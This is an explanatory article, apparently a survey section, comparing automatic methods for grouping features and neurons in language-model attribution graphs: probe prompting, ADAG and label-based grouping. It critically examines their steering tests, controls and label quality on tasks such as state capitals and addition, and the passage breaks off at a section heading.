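WeightLens and CircuitLens label individual features. To read an attribution graph, someone also has to sort its features into groups called supernodes, such as "Texas" or "say a capital". A feature's response to a single prompt often doesn't show which group it belongs to. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) automate the sorting by running the model on a few more prompts about the same concepts and grouping features that respond in the same way.

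### From a prompt to a signature

Probe prompting starts from the attribution graph of one "seed" prompt. Birardi and Paulo used Gemma 2 2B and a public CLT with about 2.5 million features. Their graph for the Dallas prompt had 1,182 features after they removed the least influential ones.

A language model lists the main concepts in the seed prompt, with a short description of each, and then writes four or five probe prompts. The probes keep the seed's sentence structure, and especially its small connecting words, but change the content. The next table shows the probes for Dallas, with the activations of a feature that seems at first to respond to the word "is":

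| Prompt | Where the feature is clearly active |
|---|---|
| Seed: "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" | "is" (3.6) |
| "A major city in Texas, USA is Dallas" | – |
| "The capital city of Texas is Austin" | "is" (26.3) |
| "A state in the United States is Texas" | – |
| "… serving as the seat of government for a state is the capital city" | "as" (17.0), "the" before "seat" (20.9), "is" (29.9), "the" before "capital" (62.9) |
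| "The state in which a city is located is the state containing" | – |

In the probes, this feature is by far most active just before the word "capital", which suggests that it helps the model to produce that word. It isn't a feature for "is", because such a feature would also be active before "Dallas" and "Texas", and this one isn't.

To make such comparisons automatically, the program records the token on which each feature is most active in each probe (its peak), how concentrated the activation is, and how closely the pattern resembles the one on the seed prompt. It then combines the results from all probes into a short list of numbers, the feature's "cross-prompt activation signature". One of these numbers is peak consistency, the share of probes in which the peak falls on the same token. An earlier post on the method, *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, gives the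 example of two features both strongly active on "Dallas" in the seed prompt. One peaks on "Dallas" in 90% of the probes, while the other does so in only 40% and otherwise peaks on "is", "city" or "state". Their peak consistencies are 0.9 and 0.4, and only the first feature reliably detects "Dallas".

### Four roles and a name

Fixed rules then give each feature one of four roles, and the role determines how the program names it:

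| Role | Behaviour across the probes | Name |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | Peaks on the same content word almost every time | That word, e.g. "iPhone" |
| Concept | Peaks on several related content words | The content word with the strongest activation, e.g. "Hopper" |
| Relationship | Active across much of each probe, with no clear peak | The content word with the strongest activation, e.g. "(capital) related" |
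| Say X | Peaks on function words, such as "is" or "the", in a later layer | The content word it seems to promote, e.g. "Say (Austin)" |

The program applies the rules in a fixed order of priority, and every decision depends on numerical thresholds that a researcher can inspect and change. The dictionary rule depends on peak consistency and the number of different peak tokens. For relationship features, the earlier post gives a median sparsity below 0.45, where 1 means activation on a single token and 0 means activation spread over many. A "say X" feature must peak on function words in at least half of the probes, with a consistency of at least 0.90, and must be in layer 7 or later. A fallback rule can assign the dictionary role to features that are fairly specific but fit no other rule.

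The program uses a list of 87 English function words. When a feature peaks on one of them, the program searches up to seven tokens away for the nearest content word. It searches forwards from "is" and "the", backwards from "of", and in both directions from conjunctions and punctuation. Because the list is in English, the method produced no coherent groups for a French prompt until Birardi and Paulo added French function words.

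These rules give the feature in the first table the name "Say (capital)". The name is reasonable but may be too narrow, since the feature is also active before "Austin" and "seat of government". Like Neuronpedia's "say X" labels, the name is only an inference from the words that follow.

Features with the same role and name form a supernode. On the Dallas graph, the program put 458 features into eight groups: "capital", "state", "Texas", "Dallas", "Austin", "Say (capital)", "Say (Texas)" and "Say (Austin)". A human-made version on Neuronpedia has five groups with about 21 features in total. The automatic version has higher completeness and replacement scores, but it keeps about 20 times as many features, which would tend to raise both scores regardless of how well it grouped them.

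A feature's name can change from one graph to another. The Dallas graph and a matching one for Oakland, California, shared 148 features, and 119 of them were in the same supernode in both. Of the other 29, 15 moved from "Say (Austin)" to "Say (Sacramento)". These features can't be specific to Austin, so the name describes what they seem to do on one prompt, not what they mean in general. Some name changes are errors. When the same feature appeared in the graphs of two US cities, its two names were unrelated about 7% of the time. For prompts about characters in books, the figure was about 40%, which Birardi and Paulo think is partly because the program has trouble matching literary names.

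### Testing the groups by swapping entities

Birardi and Paulo turned Lindsey and colleagues' swap of Texas for California into a standard test of supernode labels and ran it 44,596 times, including controls. To swap Oakland for Dallas, for example, they ran the model on the Oakland prompt, suppressed the supernodes for Oakland and amplified those from the Dallas graph. The swap succeeded if the model's continuation contained "Austin".

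By default, they multiply the contributions of suppressed features by −2 and those of amplified features by 20. They don't hold attention constant, so the change can spread through the model as usual.

Each prompt has three "fields". In the capitals task, these are the city that the model reads, the state that links the city to the answer, and the capital. A swap can change one, two or all three fields, which makes seven combinations. If a swap fails at the default strength, the program tries a series of strengths from 0.1 to 20, then up to six more in the range where the output changes fastest.

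A large enough disturbance can remove the original answer whatever the features mean, so Birardi and Paulo repeated each swap with random features. Each random set matched the labelled set in size and in its spread over the layers, but included no features from the relevant supernodes. At the default settings, random sets removed the original capital 83% of the time, and labelled supernodes did so 93% of the time. In the books task, random sets removed the original author more often than labelled supernodes did (88% against 64%). The loss of the original answer is therefore weak evidence for a label, and the useful measure is whether the right new answer appears. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* also subtracts the effect of random features in the same layers when it measures a circuit's effect.

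The other control tests whether labels matter once an intervention uses influential features. It ignores the labels, ranks the features in each graph by their influence on the output, and takes them from the top until their total influence reaches that of the labelled set. If the labelled features had a total influence of 0.05, and the top three features had 0.02, 0.02 and 0.015, the control would use those three.

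These are the success rates in the four tasks:

| Task | Pairs | Labelled supernodes | Random features | High-influence features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Author of the book with a character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founder of the company that makes a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First name of a painting's painter | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

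Labelled supernodes did far better than both controls in the first three tasks. For capitals, 1,686 pairs succeeded only with labelled supernodes and 5 only with high-influence features. For paintings, the high-influence control covered only 56 of the 90 pairs. Labelled supernodes succeeded on 16.1% of those 56, and the difference from the control could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23).

Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. It gives the labelled success rate for products as 41.7% in one place and 50.0% in another, for the same number of pairs. It also reports that a single random set succeeded on 4.6% of capital swaps at the default strength, but gives only 0.7% for the best of three random sets after a search over strengths. Taking the best of three can't lower a success rate, so the two figures must come from different calculations. This discrepancy is too small to change the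 conclusion, because even if three random sets each succeeded on a different 4.6% of pairs, their combined rate before the search would be about 14%, far below 72.8%.

The definition of success is also generous. A swap counts if the full answer appears, if the first token the model produces is part of the answer, or if any content word of the answer with at least three letters appears anywhere in the continuation, so "Mark" is enough for "Mark Zuckerberg". Birardi and Paulo adopted this rule after checking outputs by hand, because a stricter one missed many correct answers that came a token late or in a different form. But the rule can also count doubtful cases as successes. In a swap from Seurat's *La Grande Jatte* to Monet's *Water Lilies*, the probability of "Claude" peaked at about 6% and "Georges" remained more likely, yet the swap counted. The controls use the same rule, so it is unlikely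 to explain the large gaps.

### Automatic groups against human ones

The Dallas graph is the only one in the study with a public human grouping. Birardi and Paulo therefore fixed Dallas as the target and used cities in the other 49 states as sources. They amplified either the automatic Dallas supernodes or the human ones. In both cases, they suppressed automatic supernodes for the source city. A state counted as a success if any combination of fields produced "Austin".

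The automatic supernodes succeeded for 40 of the 49 states and the human ones for 38, a difference too small to rank the methods. The automatic supernodes contained many features that a person would leave out, so a typical swap amplified about 97 of their features, compared with about 4 for the human ones. The human supernodes also worked at a lower median strength, 2.0 compared with 4.1.

The human supernodes had no successes in 49 states when Birardi and Paulo shuffled the labels among the same features, even though the shuffled version had the same seven combinations and the same search over strengths as the correctly labelled one.

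Amplifying the most influential features in the Dallas graph also worked poorly. The top 21 succeeded for 3 states, the top 100 for 6 and the top 200 for 1. But in an earlier version of this control, Birardi and Paulo let the high-influence features keep their automatic labels, so that the program could choose among fields. The top 200 then succeeded for 82% of states, the same rate as the full automatic grouping. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from using the labels to decide which influential features to leave out.

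### How much comes from choosing the best settings

The headline results take the best outcome for each pair, over several combinations of fields and many strengths. A researcher who had to choose one setting in advance would succeed much less often:

| Task | All three fields | Best fixed combination | Best combination for each pair | With strength search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 31.5% | 43.6% (state, capital) | 69.8% | 72.8% |
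| Books | 5.6% | 66.7% (book, author) | 76.7% | 77.8% |
| Products | 23.5% | 34.1% (company, founder) | 41.7% | 41.7% |
| Paintings | 3.3% | 6.7% (first name) | 13.3% | 18.9% |

For capitals, choosing the fields separately for each pair adds 26 percentage points, and the search over strengths adds only 3. The random control used the same search over strengths and still almost never succeeded, so that search alone doesn't explain the results. This control is a weaker check on the choice of fields, because it allowed a choice among three random sets instead of seven combinations. The high-influence control allowed no choice of fields. The control with shuffled labels is the closest match, but it covers only one target city and the human grouping.

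Of the two main controls, random sets match the labelled sets in number of features and layer but not in influence, while high-influence sets match them in total influence but usually contain far fewer features. The Dallas test with the top 100 features comes closest to matching both number and influence, but it covers only one target. It used about as many features as the automatic supernodes, and those features had about twice the influence.

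Adding the city features to a swap of state and capital features lowers the success rate from 43.6% to 31.5%. Adding the character features to a swap of book and author features lowers it from 66.7% to 5.6%. Birardi and Paulo suggest that city and character features represent the model's input rather than what it should output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) found a similar difference among SAE features. One feature that was strongly active on the word "primary" had little useful effect when amplified, and at high strength it made the model repeat "school". Features with a clear effect on the output produced more fluent and relevant text, even when it was less clear which inputs activated them.

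Swapping only the linking field gives the best evidence that the model takes two steps, since it isn't surprising that the model produces "Austin" when researchers amplify features that directly promote it. When they changed only the state, the correct new capital still appeared in 24.1% of pairs, and when they changed only the book, the correct new author appeared in 63.3%. Both rates are for the default strength, without choosing among combinations.

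### What the failures reveal about the labels

Some swaps fail because the intervention is too strong. In swaps to Oklahoma, the default strength often made the model begin with a fragment of computer code, while a strength of 5 produced "Oklahoma City". Birardi and Paulo also tried raising the strength above 20, to 50, 100 and 200, on 80 near misses, but this produced no new successes.

Other failures suggest that a label is wrong. In a swap from Vermont to Kansas, the model named Hutchinson, a city in Kansas, instead of Topeka, the capital. The "Kansas" group seems to contain features for Kansas cities in general. In a swap from Windows to the virtual-reality company Oculus, amplifying the "company" features made the model produce "Rift", an Oculus product, instead of "Palmer", the founder's first name. Those features evidently represent the product more than the company. A test based only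 on activating texts might miss such faults, because texts about the Rift usually mention Oculus too.

The rules are another source of error, since Birardi and Paulo set the thresholds by hand. When they raised or lowered each of the four main thresholds by 10%, at most 1.5% of features changed roles. They developed the method on capitals and applied it unchanged to the other three tasks, so the strong result for books is evidence that the thresholds work for more than capitals.

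Stable roles can still be too coarse. When Birardi and Paulo clustered about 8,000 features by their signatures without using the rules, the methods that set the number of clusters automatically found between 8 and 13. The dictionary role seems to combine two different kinds of feature. One feature assigned to it by the fallback rule is named "Island", from "Rhode Island". In the probes, this feature activates most strongly (11.5) on "is" before "the capital city", in a sentence that doesn't mention Rhode Island, and its activation on "Island" is at most 9.6.

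The controls can't show whether the method works beyond short questions, because all four tasks require a fact that the model can reach in two steps. All four also use the same small model and set of transcoders. The evidence is less varied than the number of pairs suggests, since the 90 book pairs come from only ten characters. Success also depends heavily on the target. Nevada, Maine, New Hampshire, Vermont and Alaska seldom worked as targets, probably because the model was unlikely to name their capitals even without steering. The painting task is also difficult because its answers are first names, such as "Claude" or "Pablo", which have many associations outside art.

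The swap test also doesn't show that probe prompting is better than other ways to group features. The paper added the swaps in its June 2026 version but didn't try them on groups made by other methods. The first version, from November 2025, had no steering experiments. It compared probe prompting on a single graph with two simple clustering methods, one based on similar activations and one on nearby layers. One measure was how often the members of a group peaked on the same token, which favours a method that uses peaks to form the groups. Patel and colleagues later grouped features for the same model and a similar capitals task, but didn't compare their method directly with probe prompting. *ADAG* (2026), another alternative, was already available in April 2026. It needs no probe prompts and groups features by what contributes to them and what they contribute to.

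## Grouping features by what causes them and what they cause

Arora and colleagues sorted the neurons of the Dallas circuit by hand, and their next system, ADAG, automates that work. It traces an attribution graph for every prompt in a set, then measures which parts of each prompt activate a neuron and which outputs the neuron promotes. It groups neurons that are similar in both respects, and language models label the groups.

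This avoids grouping neurons by their individual labels, which can leave most of them ungrouped. Patel and colleagues grouped by label and, on questions about capitals, placed only 21.6% of neurons in a group, compared with 60.2% of transcoder features. Part of the gap is probably because they kept about 148 neurons per graph but only 45 features, and the extra neurons had less influence on the answer.

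### Attribution profiles

ADAG describes a neuron by an "attribution profile", which consists of two lists of numbers for each prompt. If neuron i has activation a_i, the lists are:

Attr_i(t) = e_t · ∂a_i/∂e_t, for each token t of the prompt

Contrib_i(k) = a_i · ∂y_k/∂a_i, for each likely next token k

Here e_t is the input embedding of token t, and y_k is the logit of output token k. The gradients come from RelP, as in the earlier neuron study, so the attributions to all the tokens add up to the neuron's activation.

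Suppose a neuron has an activation of 4 on the Dallas question, with 3 units coming from "Dallas" and 1 from "state". Each unit of activation raises the logit of "Austin" by 0.5 and lowers that of "Sacramento" by 0.25. The neuron's contributions are then 2 to "Austin" and −1 to "Sacramento". These numbers include effects that pass through other neurons, whereas an edge in the graph measures only a direct effect. A neuron in an early layer can therefore contribute a lot to "Austin" even if it acts entirely through later layers.

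An experiment on Llama 3.1 8B suggests why the first list is necessary. ADAG's developers found that the eight tokens before a neuron's activation explain it well only for neurons in the first three of the model's 32 layers. An explainer that receives a short excerpt around each activation may therefore not have the words that caused it. The distance between a neuron and its effect also varies by layer. The early-layer neurons that contribute most to a prediction tend to be further back in the text than the later-layer ones.

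In later layers, most of the attribution goes to a marker at the beginning of the text. Attention heads often give this marker a large weight, although it has no content. ADAG leaves it out of the profiles because otherwise many unrelated neurons would look alike. However, comparisons of late neurons then depend on a small part of their input. If the marker accounted for 80% of a neuron's attribution, for instance, ADAG would compare that neuron with others using only the remaining 20%.

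### From profiles to groups

To compare two neurons on one prompt, ADAG calculates the cosine similarity of their attributions and, separately, of their contributions. If one neuron contributes 4 to "Austin" and 3 to "Texas", and another contributes 3 and 4, the similarity of their contributions is (4×3 + 3×4) / (5×5) = 0.96. ADAG replaces negative similarities with zero and takes the harmonic mean of the two numbers:

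s = 2pq / (p + q)

where p is the similarity of the inputs and q that of the outputs, and s is zero if either of them is zero. The final similarity of two neurons is the average of s over all the prompts. The harmonic mean is high only if both numbers are high, as these invented pairs show:

| Pair of neurons | Inputs | Outputs | ADAG's score | Plain mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same input, similar effects | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
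| Same input, almost unrelated effects | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.5 |
| Same input, opposite effects | 0.9 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.25 |

With a plain mean, the third pair would count as somewhat similar, so a neuron that promotes "Austin" could end up in the same group as one that suppresses it. Steering that group would push the answer in both directions at once, and no short label could describe the group's effect.

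ADAG sorts the neurons by spectral clustering, which treats them as points in a network with links as strong as their similarities. The method looks for coordinates that place strongly linked neurons close together. In its simplest form, it looks for coordinates f that keep this sum small:

Σ A_ij (f_i − f_j)²

where A_ij is the similarity of neurons i and j, and the sum covers every pair. Take four neurons, with similarities of 0.9 between the first and second, 0.8 between the third and fourth, 0.1 between the second and third, and 0 otherwise. Giving the first two a coordinate of 1 and the other two −1 breaks only the weak link, so the sum is 0.1 × 2² = 0.4. Pairing the first with the fourth and the second with the third breaks both strong links, and the sum is 6.8.

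In practice, the coordinates come from the eigenvectors of a matrix called the Laplacian, and a simpler algorithm then sorts the points into k groups, where the researcher chooses k. ADAG uses a normalised Laplacian, which adjusts for the total strength of each neuron's links:

L = I − D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2)

where D is a diagonal matrix of those totals. Without the adjustment, the method has a greater tendency to split off a few weakly connected neurons and leave the rest in one large group.

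The developers compared this design with several alternatives, including the unnormalised Laplacian (D − A) and the plain mean. Spectral clustering requires similarities that aren't negative, so using the plain mean involves either setting negative values to zero or adding 1 to every value and dividing by 2, which gives completely unrelated neurons a similarity of 0.5. ADAG's own design had the lowest rate of groups that mixed promoting and suppressing neurons, and its groups were balanced in size and cohesive. The low rate of mixing is expected, because the harmonic mean assigns no similarity to pairs with opposite effects. None of these measures tests whether the neurons in a group serve a single function in the model.

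### Labels for inputs and for outputs

Each group gets two descriptions, one for each half of its profile. For the inputs, the explainer receives prompts with markers around the tokens that contributed most to the group's activation, whereas a standard pipeline marks the tokens on which the neurons are active. The marking threshold is the highest percentile in a list that still leaves at least one distinct piece of text marked. In tests on state capitals, this worked better than marking more text. Scoring uses simulation as usual, except that the simulator predicts attributions instead of activations.

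The explainer for outputs receives a list of prompts with possible next tokens. Each token has a score from −10 to 10, which is positive if the group promotes the token and negative if the group suppresses it. The simulator receives the explainer's description and the same prompts and tokens, and predicts the scores. The instructions for both explainers refer to a single neuron, although the explainers describe a group.

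Another language model turns the two descriptions into a label of one to three words. It labels all the groups together to make the labels distinctive, and it writes labels for suppressing groups in the form "not[southern capitals]".

To compare machine descriptions with human ones, ADAG's developers used eight hand-made groups from the Dallas circuit. These are the six groups from the earlier neuron study plus "location" and "say a location". An expert wrote descriptions from the same information that the explainer received, and the same simulator scored both:

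| Group | Inputs: machine | Inputs: human | Outputs: machine | Outputs: human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 0.941 | 0.784 | 0.946 | 0.610 |
| Texas | 0.871 | 0.925 | 0.997 | 0.951 |
| capital | 0.928 | 0.907 | 0.828 | 0.792 |
| state | 0.981 | 0.933 | 0.810 | 0.477 |
| location | 0.771 | 0.618 | 0.739 | 0.579 |
| say a capital | 0.797 | 0.853 | 0.727 | 0.518 |
| say Austin | 0.437 | 0.665 | 0.598 | 0.598 |
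| say a location | 0.465 | 0.545 | 0.846 | 0.656 |
| Mean | 0.774 | 0.779 | 0.812 | 0.648 |

On average, the machine's descriptions scored as well as the expert's on inputs and clearly better on outputs. But each machine description was the best of 20, chosen by the same simulator that gave its final score. Choosing this way raises the score even if the 20 descriptions are equally good and their scores differ only by chance. For example, if the scores were normally distributed with a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.08, the best of 20 would average about 0.80. The developers report that going from 5 candidates to 20 substantially improved the input scores, but some of that gain may come from this selection effect. The expert's descriptions weren't selected this way, so the comparison can't show that the machine's descriptions are better.

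The input scores also depend on how easy a group's tokens are to identify. "Capital" and "state" appear in every question in the set, so a description that names the right word lets the simulator predict most of the attribution. The machine did worst on "say Austin" and "say a location", which are further from the prompt. For these groups, the output description is probably more reliable.

### State capitals from start to finish

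For the full test, the developers ran ADAG on 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and had it form 64 groups. They then ablated groups one at a time. These are the results for three questions, with the most likely answers after each ablation:

| Ablated group | Correct answer: Austin | Correct answer: Sacramento | Correct answer: Atlanta |
|---|---|---|---|
| "capital city first token" | Texas 93.4% | California 87.1% | Georgia 96.5% |
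| The group for the city and its state | Austin 52.7%, Oklahoma 22.1% | Sacramento 89.1%, Los 7.3% | Georgia 75.8%, Atlanta 5.5% |
| "state name bias" | Austin 94.1%, The 2.8% | Sacramento 74.2%, Los 14.6% | Atlanta 43.6%, Georgia 34.0% |
| Most other groups | Austin about 96% | Sacramento about 94% | Georgia about 63%, Atlanta about 34% |

Ablating the first group has the clearest effect. The model then names the state instead of the capital in all three cases, as expected from the group's label. Ablating the group for the city and its state has a less consistent effect. Ablating "Dallas Texas" nearly halved the probability of "Austin", but ablating "Los Angeles California" left the probability of "Sacramento" at 89%.

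The question about Georgia is a more demanding test, because the model normally gets it wrong and answers "Georgia". Of the 20 groups that the researchers ablated on this question, only ablating "state name bias" made the correct answer the most likely one. That result fits the label well, but the result of the same ablation on the Sacramento question does not, because the probability of "California" didn't fall and the main change was a rise in the probability of "Los".

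ADAG also found groups that suppress an answer, which the hand-made version lacked. Ablating one of them, "not[southern capitals]", raised "Austin" from 96.5% to 98.4%. People who choose neurons by their activation-based labels could easily miss such a group.

ADAG's grouping doesn't fully match the human one, though. People had separated "Dallas" from "Texas", which is the step that makes the circuit interesting, but ADAG put them in a single "Dallas Texas" group. This is probably because a profile covers only the input and output of the computation. A neuron that detects "Dallas" and a later one that represents Texas both get their input from the token "Dallas" and both promote "Austin", so their profiles can be almost the same even if the first neuron activates the second. The connection between them is then inside one group, where the simplified graph can't show it. Adding prompts about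 other cities in Texas might separate the two.

Many of the other groups in the Dallas graph concern different places, such as "Iowa Cedar Rapids", "Hawaii Hilo" and "Las Vegas Nevada", and had almost no effect on this answer. Of the 25 groups ablated on the Dallas question, all but three left the probability of "Austin" between 94% and 98.5%. Each group's label comes from the questions on which the group matters most, so a reader has to check how much the group affects this answer before taking its label as part of the explanation.

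### Problems with the wording

The longer descriptions behind the labels vary in quality. The input description for "Dallas Texas" lists "hard drinks" and "Virginia Beach", another gives Chicago as a state capital, and a third begins with a meaningless string of letters. The simulator selected these texts by score, which evidently doesn't guarantee that a person can make sense of them. The final summary often hides the problem, because the output description or a single city name is enough to suggest a reasonable label.

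The short labels can also change when a model writes them again. The ADAG paper gives two sets of labels for the same 64 groups. Some pairs agree closely, such as "Dallas Texas" and "Texas Dallas". But one group changes from "Oklahoma Tulsa" to "Ohio Oklahoma", and another from "not[Warwick geography]" to "not[factual answers]". A reader would expect very different effects from the last two labels.

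A run on the larger model Qwen3 32B produced a circuit that the developers considered cleaner, even though the model has more neurons. On the Dallas question, ablating the group "Austin Dallas capital" reduced the probability of "Austin" from almost 100% to 2.6% and made fragments such as "Sac", the beginning of "Sacramento", more likely. Ablating another group reduced the probability of "Austin" to 1%, and the model tended to produce formatting symbols or the words "City" and "Dallas".

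The developers describe this second group as a broad one for capitals, but its automatic label is "Sacramento S-capitals". Someone who read only this misleading label would probably dismiss the group as irrelevant to Austin, even though the grouping and the ablation were informative.

### Addition

Arithmetic is a good test of profiles because labels based on activating texts work especially badly there. In their earlier neuron study, Arora and colleagues traced all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in Llama 3.1 8B. They looked for neurons whose attribution was consistently higher or lower for sums with a particular last digit. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a neuron's attribution is higher on a random sum with that digit than on a random sum without it. A value of 0.5 means no relationship.

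Each of the ten digits has at least one neuron that strongly predicts it. One neuron has an AUROC of 0.999 for sums that end in 1, but its activation-based label is about the word "and" before lists. Another is active in the circuit mainly when the answer is in the 60s or 160s, and its label mentions Lyndon B. Johnson, probably because he was president in the 1960s. These labels may be accurate for ordinary text, but they wouldn't help anyone understand the addition circuit.

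For that search, people had to specify the property they were looking for. ADAG instead grouped the neurons by their profiles, without any information about digits, and produced labels such as "sums near 42", "correct even sums" and "first operand 13". When Patel and colleagues grouped transcoder features by their written labels on about 200 addition problems, only 12 of 1,885 groups had names that described an arithmetic mechanism. The two studies used different models and kinds of unit, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that effects on the output contain information that activating texts lack.

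ADAG examines one problem, 18 + 24, in detail. It checks the labels by plotting how much each group contributes across all the sums. The group labeled "sums near 42" matters for sums around 40, but also for sums around 140, which its label omits. The group labeled "correct even operand sums" matters when the sum is even.

The steering results are weaker than those for capitals. The developers ablated each of the 57 groups in this circuit and then doubled each one, and no single change altered the top answer, 42. Several groups may do overlapping work, so the others could still produce the answer when one is removed. Some smaller effects support the labels. For example, ablating "correct even operand sums" raised the probabilities of the odd answers 41 and 43 from close to zero to 2.8% and 1.5%.

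Another group, "first operand echo", had the opposite effect from the one its label implies. The most likely wrong answer to 18 + 24 is 18, which repeats the first number. Ablating the group raised the probability of 18 from about 8% to 24%, and doubling the group lowered it to 0.3%. The label might hold for other sums in the set, but on this one the group seems to prevent the echo. Ablating "sums near 42" hardly changed the answer, even though its label seems relevant.

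### The number of groups and the choice of prompts

Researchers have to choose the number of groups in advance. ADAG uses 64 for the 50 questions about capitals, 256 for the 10,000 sums and 20 for a study of harmful medical advice. Too few groups would combine neurons with different roles, and too many would split one role across several groups. The published labels show possible signs of both. One capitals group promotes answers about both Nebraska and Kentucky, which have little in common as answers to these questions. For 18 + 24, four separate groups have the label "not[correct sums]". They may differ in ways that a three-word label can't express, or they may be fragments of one group.

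A label also describes a group only within the set of prompts that produced it. The explainer for outputs has to describe what a group promotes "given a specific dataset", and every capitals prompt is a question of the same form. A neuron that ADAG places in "Dallas Texas" may do something else in a story or a program, and its profile wouldn't show this. Similarly, profiles from addition problems can identify the role in sums of the neuron with the Johnson label, but they would miss the history that its activation-based label mentions. That label doesn't mention sums.

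Even within one set of prompts, each neuron belongs to a single group. The similarity score averages over prompts, so two neurons that work together on a few questions and separately on the rest may end up in different groups. The developers traced all 10,000 sums in about six hours on four GPUs, so tracing more prompts is feasible. However, a more varied set would make the averages harder to interpret and would probably need more groups. ADAG therefore suits a researcher who has a particular behaviour in mind and can write many prompts that produce it.

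## Grouping features by their written labels

ADAG needs a set of prompts to group neurons, and probe prompting needs a few extra prompts for every graph. Patel and colleagues used a simpler method that needs only one graph. They had a language model label every feature in the graph separately, then sort the labels into supernodes. This takes little enough compute that they ran it on 1,000 graphs for sentences from Wikipedia. The method also tests how much of a circuit ordinary single-feature labels can explain. In a 2025 review of circuit research, Lindsey and colleagues had listed as an open question how well language models can interpret an attribution graph.

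### From labels to supernodes

Patel and colleagues used Gemma 2 2B with per-layer transcoders, and GPT-5 mini for every step of the labelling. For each feature, GPT-5 mini receives five activating texts, the tokens that the feature most strongly promotes and suppresses, and the prompt behind the graph. It writes a label of one to five words and a short elaboration. The instructions treat the activating texts as the main evidence, and the output tokens as useful only if they form a clear pattern. These are some of the labels for the Dallas graph:

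| Label | Elaboration, shortened |
|---|---|
| Texas (state) | Active on Texas place names; promotes "Texas", "TX" and "Texan" |
| Dallas (city) | Active on mentions of Dallas and its local institutions |
| capital (economics) | Active on "capital" in texts about loans and markets |
| say capital city | Active on words such as "in" and "from" before a place; promotes "Washington" and "Beijing" |
| say "governor" | Active on state names; promotes "governor" |

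GPT-5 mini then groups the features by label in three passes. In the first, it reads the labels of the 50 most influential features and proposes named groups. In the second, it goes through the remaining features in batches of 50 and assigns each one to an existing group, leaves it ungrouped or, rarely, starts a new group. In the third, it merges equivalent groups, drops irrelevant ones and moves misplaced features. In every pass, its input also includes the prompt and the subject model's three most likely next tokens.

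The strictest rule is to group features labeled "X" separately from features labeled "say X". For example, a feature that responds to Texas place names and one that makes the model produce the word "Texas" belong to different steps of the model's computation, and merging them would hide this. Features that suppress X get their own group for the same reason.

Another rule tells GPT-5 mini to leave out features that are weak, unrelated to the prompt or purely grammatical. People don't always leave out grammatical features. One of the five groups in Hanna and colleagues' hand-made Dallas graph is "preposition followed by place name". The rule could also remove part of a circuit, for example when the model has to choose "are" after "The keys on the cabinet" because "keys" is plural. The general instructions make an exception for prompts about grammar, but the instructions for the first pass forbid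 grammatical groups "under any circumstances". *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) labels and groups SAE features in a single pass, using a prompt that allows groups based on grammatical role.

A third rule, for words with several meanings, would put "capital (economics)" in a fallback group called "capital (general)", apart from the features for capital cities. This makes the groups easier to read, but it could separate features that do the same job. The economics feature may just respond to the word "capital" in the prompt and help activate "say a capital", in which case its usual subject is irrelevant. Researchers ignored such differences when they grouped the three "digital" features in an acronym graph. To determine whether the economics feature does the same job as the capital-city features, GPT-5 mini would need to see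 its connections, which the pipeline doesn't provide.

### Comparison with human groups

Patel and colleagues compared their groups with human-made ones on 15 graphs that came with Hanna and colleagues' software. The graphs' prompts include a question about Michael Jordan's sport asked in three languages, analogies between countries and currencies, sentences that test grammar, and two one-digit sums.

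They adapted detection scoring to groups. For every group, whether made by a human or automatically, a language model labels the members and then writes one description of the group from those labels. In "feature detection", a judge model reads the group's description and ten feature labels, and must pick the one label that belongs to the group. In "text detection", it reads the description and ten texts, and must pick the five that activate features in the group. The wrong options come from ungrouped features in the same graph.

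| Grouping | Feature detection | Text detection | Features grouped | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 66.6% | 81.8% | 33.7 | 6.6 |
| Pipeline, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% | 26.9 | 7.1 |
| Pipeline, top 100 features | 83.1% | 82.1% | 48.5 | 7.1 |
| Pipeline, top 200 features | 81.9% | 81.7% | 88.5 | 8.1 |
| Pipeline, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% | 207.5 | 8.3 |
| Random groups | 22.1% | 54.7% | – | – |
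| Guessing | 10% | 50% | – | – |

With the top-50 setting, the pipeline's groups are about the same size as the human ones. The two score the same on text detection, but the pipeline's groups score 14 percentage points higher on feature detection.

That lead is probably weak evidence about which groups are better, because feature detection favours groups made from labels. GPT-5 mini groups features with similar labels, and the judge then has to match a label to a summary of similar labels. A person might group features with quite different labels because they all promote the same later feature, and that group could score badly even if it is correct. Even random groups scored 22.1%, more than twice the rate for guessing, probably because a group's description draws on the label that the judge has to find.

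The scores also depend on the choice of wrong options. Feature detection hardly changes between the top 50 and the top 200 features, then jumps to 93.4% when the pipeline sorts all of them. With every feature sorted, most of those related to a group are probably in it, so the wrong options are easy to reject. The human annotators selected only about 34 features per graph. If they put six Texas features in a group and left out ten others, the judge might have to choose between two labels about Texas. The top-50 setting leaves out a similar number of features, so this problem doesn't explain its lead over the human groups, but it makes the 93.4% figure hard to compare with the human groups' score.

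GPT-5 mini had also judged its own work, so Patel and colleagues repeated the test with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 as judges. The pipeline kept its large lead on feature detection. On text detection, the human groups scored slightly higher than the full pipeline with both new judges (81.9% against 81.3%, and 72.0% against 70.9%). Changing the judge doesn't remove the bias towards similar labels, because every judge reads the same labels.

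On text detection, the fairer measure, the automatic groups are about as coherent as the human ones. Text detection doesn't measure whether either set has the right groups for explaining the answer. For a prompt about the season after spring, the pipeline found a "say summer" group where people had made a broader group about seasons. For the French version of the Michael Jordan prompt, it found a "say football" group that competed with the right answer. Both groups could help a reader, but neither score measures this.

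The third pass also matters more for the reader than for the scores. When the pipeline sorted every feature, this pass reduced the average number of groups from 11.1 to 8.3. Feature detection scores rose slightly in three of the five settings Patel and colleagues tried and fell slightly in the other two.

### Finding the step between a city and a capital

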